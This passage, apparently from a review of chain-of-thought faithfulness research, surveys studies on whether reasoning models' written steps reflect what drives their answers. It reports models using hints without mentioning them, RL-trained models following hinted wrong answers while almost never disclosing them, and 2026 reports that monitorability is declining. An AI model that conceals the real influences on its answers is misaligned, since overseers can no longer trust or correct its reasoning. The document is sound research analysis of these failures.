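The classifier clearly learned something from single-program SAFIM tasks, especially for QwQ. In most of the other rows, it did about as well as the constant guess or worse. The comparison is somewhat unfair on the linked tasks, because the classifier had no information that wrong answers had become far more common on SAFIM. Still, a useless classifier can have high accuracy. One that Fang and colleagues trained on all three levels was right about 94% of R1's single-function chains but identified none of the failures.

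Longer chains with more segments tended to be wrong more often. In separate code-translation tasks, deep trees did better than broad ones. On some tasks, length alone predicted much less reliably than the full set of features, and leaving out the tree features lowered accuracy for R1 on SAFIM. A chain's shape therefore seems to contain some information that its length doesn't.

These are correlations, and a hidden common cause could produce them. Suppose a model attempts 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones, and solves 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones whether or not it branches. It branches on 20 of the easy problems and 80 of the hard ones. Of the 100 chains with branching, 18 + 32 = 50 are right. Of the 100 without it, 72 + 8 = 80 are right. A classifier could use branching to predict failure, but preventing the model from branching wouldn't help, because the difficulty of the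 problems causes both the branching and the failures.

To test the effect of branching itself, researchers would have to fix the text up to a certain point, make only some continuations branch, and compare the answers. Fang and colleagues had the models retry some failed problems with advice based on the features. R1 solved 16 of 20 failed single-function problems, and QwQ solved 13 of 332 failed problems from the hardest SAFIM tasks. These figures don't show that changing the shape of the reasoning helped, because the researchers chose only chains they knew were wrong, and a second attempt sometimes succeeds without advice.

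The same distinction applies to activations inside the network. Wang and Xu used activations to rank branches and described them as correlated with the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues changed the activations and got different answers, which is evidence that activations affect the answers.

### Cost and sampling error

Resampling takes a lot of computation. Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens, or $2, for each short reply they analysed. A chain in *Thought Anchors* has about 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens. Sampling 100 continuations per sentence would take about 30 million tokens for one chain, assuming the continuations average half the length of the full chain. Macar and colleagues consider the method more suitable for analysis afterwards than for monitoring a model while it works.

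Estimates from even 100 continuations are quite uncertain. If half are right, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such samples has a standard error of 7. Effects of a few points are therefore hard to detect, and among 144 sentences several will appear to matter by chance. Using only the continuations whose new sentence differs from the original makes the sample smaller, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the results become unreliable with fewer than about ten.

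Macar and colleagues tried an approach that needs less compute in a study of how a model screens job applicants. They generated 500 chains for each version of a résumé, resampled once from each sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. This gives an average effect for each kind of statement. For example, remarks that a candidate was overqualified made the model less likely to offer an interview. The approach can't show which sentence mattered in a particular chain.

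### Influences that never appear in the text

Resampling tests the sentences a model wrote, but something in the prompt can affect the answer even if no sentence mentions it. To study this, Macar and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the probability of the suggested answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each, they picked a chain that reached this answer without mentioning the hint.

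They then copied the beginning of the chain into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue it 100 times. The more of the chain they copied, the more often the model chose the suggested answer. In most cases the increase was gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The word "wait" also appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint, so the hint seems to have made it less likely to reconsider.

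The answers depended on the written steps, since those steps alone misled a model that had never seen the hint. But nothing in the steps explained why they favored one option. Macar and colleagues describe this as biased reasoning rather than an invented justification for an answer the model had already chosen. Because they selected questions on which the hint worked and picked the chains by hand, the results don't show how common this is.

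The résumé study had a similar result. Chains in such tasks almost never mention an applicant's ethnicity or gender, but the model made different remarks about identical résumés depending on the name. These differences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between Black women and White men, though this figure is correlational because it comes from a regression. In both studies, the researchers detected the influence only because they knew what to vary in the prompt. Resampling a single chain with the hint or the name still in place would not have revealed it.

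## 2025 to 2026: what reasoning models state and what they leave out

Macar and colleagues detected a hint's influence by removing the hint from the prompt and having the model continue the same reasoning. Researchers at Anthropic used a simpler comparison to measure how often a reasoning model's output mentions a hint that changed its answer.

### Hints that go unmentioned

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included a professor's opinion, the answer placed in data attached to the question, and code that would grade the reply. When a model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned relying on the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains that left out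 the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers made the mentions more frequent at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of six training environments it mentioned the hint in less than 2% of its chains. The reward depended only on the answer, with no penalty for mentioning hints, and copying a hinted answer doesn't require any written work.

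Tests of this kind can understate disclosure. In Anthropic's earlier version, a model counted as using the hint if it failed a question without the hint and then answered correctly with it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that a second attempt can also succeed by luck. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 GPQA questions without hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time. Anthropic's later work corrected for random guessing, but a model that can rule out one or two options guesses correctly more often than chance.

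An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model fails 100 questions, then gets 60 right with a hint and mentions the hint in 15 of those. The disclosure rate appears to be 25%. But if the model gets 31% of the questions right when it ignores the hint, the hint produced only about 42 of the 60 correct answers. The true rate is then 15 out of 42, or 36%. The correction is large, but the model would still leave most uses of the hint unmentioned.

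### Correct answers after invalid searches

Hint tests don't show what the rest of the text contributes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) studied this with a task in which a program can check every written step. They trained small models, with about 380 million parameters, to find paths through 30 × 30 mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a written record of an A* search and the resulting path.

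The records use two operations, "create" and "close". The line "create 5 7 c3 c9" adds the cell at position (5, 7) to the list of cells to explore, with 3 moves made so far and an estimated 9 still to go. A "close" line marks a cell as explored. The checker follows the lines in order and rejects the record if, for example, it enters a wall, closes a cell that isn't on the list, or leads to a different path from the one the model gives.

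One model, tested on loop-free mazes like those in its training data, found a valid path 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those paths came with a valid record. A second model was trained and tested on mazes with loops, and only 81.1% of its valid paths came with a valid record. In a separate test on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, that share was as low as 51.8%.

This standard is strict because one malformed line invalidates a record that may run to thousands of tokens. Malformed lines were the most common error, so a model could have used most of a record that the checker rejected.

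The next experiment is harder to explain this way. Valmeekam and colleagues paired each training maze and its correct path with the search record from a different maze.

| Training data | Loop-free mazes | Mazes with loops |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | – |
| Correct search records and paths | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Swapped search records and correct paths | 83.3% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped records never wrote a valid record, yet they found more paths than the models trained on correct records. In a smaller experiment, models trained on a mix of correct and swapped records tended to do worse than models trained on either kind alone. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that a consistent pattern matters more than what the text means.

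Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct paths, didn't reliably make the records more valid. On mazes with loops, the accuracy of the model trained on correct records rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On mazes without loops, that share stayed at about 98%.

The experiment doesn't show why irrelevant records help. They still contain general information about mazes and legal moves, and writing them gives the model more computation before it gives a path. The model also writes the path as a series of moves, so it may work out part of the route while answering.

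### Whether the maze result carries over

Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model already trained on large amounts of text. They trained it further on 50,000 loop-free mazes, with the search records written as English sentences. The table shows the share of correct paths on three kinds of maze.

| Further training | Same kind as in training | Long corridors | Open caves |
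|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 14.5% |
| Paths only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct records | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped records | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

They conclude that their findings can extend to pretrained models, since training with swapped records greatly improved on the untrained model. But training on paths alone helped at least as much on all three kinds of maze. Compared with training on paths alone, swapped records made little difference on the first two kinds and worsened results on the third. Correct records added 21 points on mazes with long corridors, and every correct path there came with a valid record.

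The most surprising result, that irrelevant records help as much as correct ones, mostly did not carry over to a model about twenty times larger. The weaker result did carry over to the open caves, where only a third of the correct paths had valid records. But this evidence comes from one model and one kind of puzzle, and Valmeekam and colleagues note that the model may have seen maze problems before.

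The swapped records show that a model can learn to do well without meaningful intermediate text, but not that a model which writes meaningful steps ignores them when it answers. Researchers tested that question directly by altering or resampling the steps of larger models, and found that some steps change the answer and many don't.

### Should the text be read as thinking?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the maze results to argue more broadly against calling intermediate text "thinking". Reinforcement learning of the kind used for R1 rewards the answer regardless of what the intermediate text means, so nothing in that training ties the text to the computation. A model trained on human writing also tends to produce phrases like "aha" because people write them. A person says "aha" after something has changed in their mind, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue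 that the only difference at a model's next step is one more token in the context.

That last point proves less than it seems to. Bigelow and colleagues found that a single token can redirect a whole reply, so adding "wait" to the context may matter a great deal. But its effect has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from what the word means in English.

Kambhampati and colleagues also describe a study by their group in which seeing a model's intermediate text made people more likely to accept an answer they couldn't check themselves, whether or not it was right. In another study, training smaller models on R1's long, meandering text gave the best accuracy, but users rated that text lowest for interpretability. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend checking solutions instead of judging them by the reasoning that precedes them.

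They claim only that readers can't rely on intermediate text having a readable meaning, not that it never has one. They also exclude actions such as calls to outside software, because the meaning of those actions doesn't depend on the model. By the same reasoning, the argument applies to the text of each thought in a stored tree but not to the scores and pruning decisions, which a program acts on in a fixed way.

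*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a position between the two sides. It argues that the written tokens carry the state of the process from one computation to the next, because the model starts a new computation for every token, but that reading them as English may be the wrong way to find out what they carry. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) offers some support from arithmetic. Removing everything except numbers and symbols from the steps had little effect on performance, which seemed to depend on the intermediate results rather than the sentences around them. The Game of 24 search similarly passes only the remaining numbers to the next step.

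### Tasks that can't be done without writing

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for reading the text anyway. The argument depends on the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Results can move up the stack and across to later tokens, but not from a high layer back to a low one. The only way around this is for the model to write a token, which it then reads in again at the bottom layer.

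The number of layers in a model limits how many steps it can perform one after another before it writes a token. A model with 80 layers that answers immediately can perform at most 80 steps in a row. If it writes 500 tokens first, it can perform 501 × 80, or about 40,000, but that sequence has to pass through the written tokens. For a task that needs more than 80 steps in a row, some of the information the model uses must therefore be in the text.

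The argument doesn't guarantee that people can understand that information. Korbak and colleagues add the empirical claim that models trained on human language tend to use words in their ordinary sense. They also distinguish a model's need to write down its reasoning from a mere tendency to do so. A model may explain an easy answer without needing to, but nothing forces that explanation to be complete, and the tendency could disappear with further training.

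Even on a hard task, the argument covers only part of the reasoning. A model could write out a long calculation and leave out why it chose to do it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this and say chains of thought can look harmless when the harmful reasoning happens elsewhere.

The maze results fit this argument better than they first appear to. Qwen3-8B solved nearly all the mazes of the familiar kind without any search record, so it didn't need to write its search in one. The small models' results are harder to reconcile with the argument, because these models did badly without records and well with irrelevant ones. They needed something from the extra text or from training on it, but apparently not the search it described.

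### METR's test of hard and easy clues

The hints in Anthropic's tests gave away the answer, so the models didn't need to write anything to use them. METR tested whether harder clues would leave more evidence in the text. It used mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which are hard to guess, and kept only those the model had failed in all ten attempts without a clue, so a correct answer with a clue was almost certainly due to the clue.

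METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some stated the answer, while others required arithmetic, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. METR also measured how often the model could work out the answer from each clue without writing anything first. If the rate was 1% or less, METR treated the clue as requiring a chain of thought.

It then applied a strict standard, under which the chain had to mention the clue, and a relaxed one, under which the chain only had to show every major step from the clue to the answer. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A chain that describes a dream about multiplying 8 by 2, gets 16 and later adds 7 fails the strict standard but passes the relaxed one. A reader could follow the calculation but would be misled about where it came from.

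METR examined 21,272 runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B received clues they could use only by writing out a calculation. Only three runs plausibly failed the relaxed standard. Under the strict standard, the models were unreliable even with these complex clues. Having to write therefore made the calculation visible, but it did not ensure that the model disclosed its source.

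In a second test, another model, o3, classified whether each answer came from a clue, using the problem and the chain but not the prompt. It was correct in 99.3% of the cases with a clue and 96.2% of those without one. It did almost as well on clues that needed no written work. A chain can evidently omit the clue and still look different from a real attempt to solve the problem.

These impressive figures depend on artificial conditions. The models often ignored the clues, so METR used a prompt that pushed them to use whatever they were given, which may also have made them more likely to mention the clues. An AI judge applied the relaxed standard, and people reviewed only the chains it marked as unfaithful, so they would have missed any it wrongly approved. The cases with and without clues also came from different problems and prompts, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

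The detector's false alarms would matter more if the behaviour were rare. If only 1 run in 1,000 used a clue, the detector would flag about 38 runs wrongly for each one it flagged correctly. That might be acceptable if someone can easily check the flagged runs, but a flag alone would be weak evidence.

### Judging a single chain

Someone reading one chain usually doesn't have a version of the prompt without the hint. Shen and colleagues used their collection of labelled chains to test eleven automatic ways of identifying unfaithful ones. They scored them by F1, which combines the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful, *P*, with the share of unfaithful chains that the method flags, *R*:

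F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table gives some of the scores, out of 100, for chains written by a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, and a stronger one, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | Llama, algebra | Llama, misconceptions | Gemini, algebra | Gemini, misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 37.4 | 42.7 | 13.6 | 34.8 |
| Add a mistake to the chain | 66.7 | 60.7 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| Force an early answer | 53.3 | 52.6 | 30.3 | 46.2 |
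| Another model judges the whole chain | 67.8 | 69.7 | 41.6 | 50.9 |

Asking another model to judge the chain generally worked best, partly because the judging model can look for the same visible signs the experts used when labeling. The table therefore shows how well each method agrees with expert readers.

Shen and colleagues suggest that unfaithful chains from stronger models are harder to detect because they are more convincing. The lower F1 scores for Gemini are only partial evidence for this, because F1 also falls when fewer chains are unfaithful. A method that flags half of all chains at random scores 44 if 40% of all chains are unfaithful and 17 if 10% are.

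The experts also judged chains with wrong answers unfaithful more often (52%) than chains with right answers (23%). Models may invent more explanations when they lack the knowledge to answer. The experts may also spot a break in an argument more easily when its conclusion is wrong.

### Training models to disclose influences

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to make models' chains of thought more faithful. In their main experiments, a model answers a question that includes a cue, such as the user's opinion. A second model reads the chain and predicts what the first would have answered without the cue. The chain counts as faithful if the prediction is right. Otherwise, the first model rewrites the chain to state the cue's influence. Training then makes the faithful chains more likely and the others less likely.

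In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong for someone to eat the last doughnut after their husband had said he was saving it, and adds, "I think the answer is no." Before training, the model called the act minor and answered no. After training, it wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but that it would adjust its reply to match the user's view. It then answered no, so the training had made the model disclose the user's influence without removing it.

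On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, a monitor that read the chains detected 12% of the influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards. The monitor falsely reported an influence less than 3% of the time, so the model hadn't simply learned to attribute every answer to a cue. The improvement extended to cues that weren't in the training data and was much larger than the gain from instructing the model to be faithful.

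The gains were much smaller when the second model had to predict answers to related questions instead of questions with the cue removed. Prediction accuracy rose by about 2 points, and on two of the four question sets the gain came from more consistent answers, not better chains. Training on one task didn't improve results on the other. The method seems to teach models to disclose particular kinds of influence more than to describe their reasoning in general.

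Training that directly shapes a model's chain of thought can make the chain look better without making it more accurate, a risk that Korbak and colleagues describe. Hase and Potts reduce this risk by testing each chain against the model's actual behaviour, but only for the prompt changes they include.

### Measurements on models from 2026

Recent results depend heavily on which text the reader sees. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared open models' initial reasoning with the answer text they give users. The table shows how often the models acknowledged a hint in each.

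| Model | Reasoning | Answer text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |

The figure for R1's reasoning is far above the 39% that Chen, Benton and colleagues found. Differences in the hints and scoring could explain much of this, since a chain can mention a hint without presenting it as the reason for the answer. The gap between the columns is the more useful result. Users of GPT-OSS-120B who saw only the answer would never learn about the hint, although the reasoning nearly always mentioned it.

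*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers can find evidence of an influence inside the network without finding a sign of it in the text, and vice versa. Monitorability means that an observer can detect a particular behaviour. In a case study on security flaws in code, changing the model's activations affected the result, but a monitor did no better than always guessing the more common outcome, even with the correct answer available. In another case study, on hints from an authority, a monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven analyses of the network failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

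For the most capable models, outsiders depend mainly on what developers disclose. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, quote OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI also reported that the model can do many more tasks without writing a chain of thought. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as harder to monitor than its earlier models' reasoning, but still legible and informative. These findings come largely from private tests, so others can't easily repeat them or compare the models.

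The wider range of tasks narrows the argument from necessary computation, because the more a model can do without writing, the fewer tasks force it to put its working in the text. Changes in design could have the same effect. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built models that pass each token through the same layers up to four times. A model with 80 layers could then run 320 steps in a row before it had to write anything. Their models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, matched ordinary models two to three times as large on most tests.

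Zhu and colleagues also report that the models' internal steps agree with their final outputs better than written chains of thought do. The internal steps might therefore be more faithful in one sense, but a reader can't inspect them as text. News reports suggested that GPT-6 Astra uses a looped design, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

### Rejected branches

Most of this evidence concerns the approach a model used. Hint tests check whether the text mentions what led the model to its answer, and METR's relaxed standard checks whether the text shows the steps from a clue to the answer. In both cases the model may also have dropped another approach, such as trying to solve the original problem, and neither test checks whether the text gives the real reason for dropping it.

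The maze records include rejected alternatives, because an A* search lists cells that are not on the final path. A false line about any of those cells makes the record invalid. The small models could therefore write about dead ends that didn't exist in the maze and still find a correct path. But the checker marks each record as valid or invalid as a whole, so the results don't show whether errors were more common in the dead ends than along the path.

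A model trained to disclose why it chose one option may still leave out why it rejected another. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Hase and Potts with cues that argued against an option. One cue labelled an answer choice as incorrect in what looked like a programmer's comment. Such cues changed the model's answer 18% of the time, about as often as cues in favour of an option (22%). The monitor was scored from 0 to 100 on a measure that combines detected influences with false alarms. Training the model raised the monitor's score from 34 to 72 for cues in favour, but only from 53 to 57 for cues against. The options were finished answers, so it's uncertain whether the same applies to partial solutions in a tree.

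The argument from necessary computation is also weaker for rejected branches. If a model needs an intermediate result later in a long calculation, it has to keep that result in the text. After it drops a branch, it may need only a record of having tried that branch, so it can leave out the reason for dropping it without affecting the rest of the search.

An evaluator in an external tree may need to write even less. If a model can tell without writing out the steps that 10, 13 and 13 can't make 24, it could give that verdict with any explanation or none, and the program would prune the branch either way. Researchers could plant a remark against one of several plans, count how many votes that plan loses, and check whether the evaluator's analysis mentions the remark. None of these studies ran that test on a tree.
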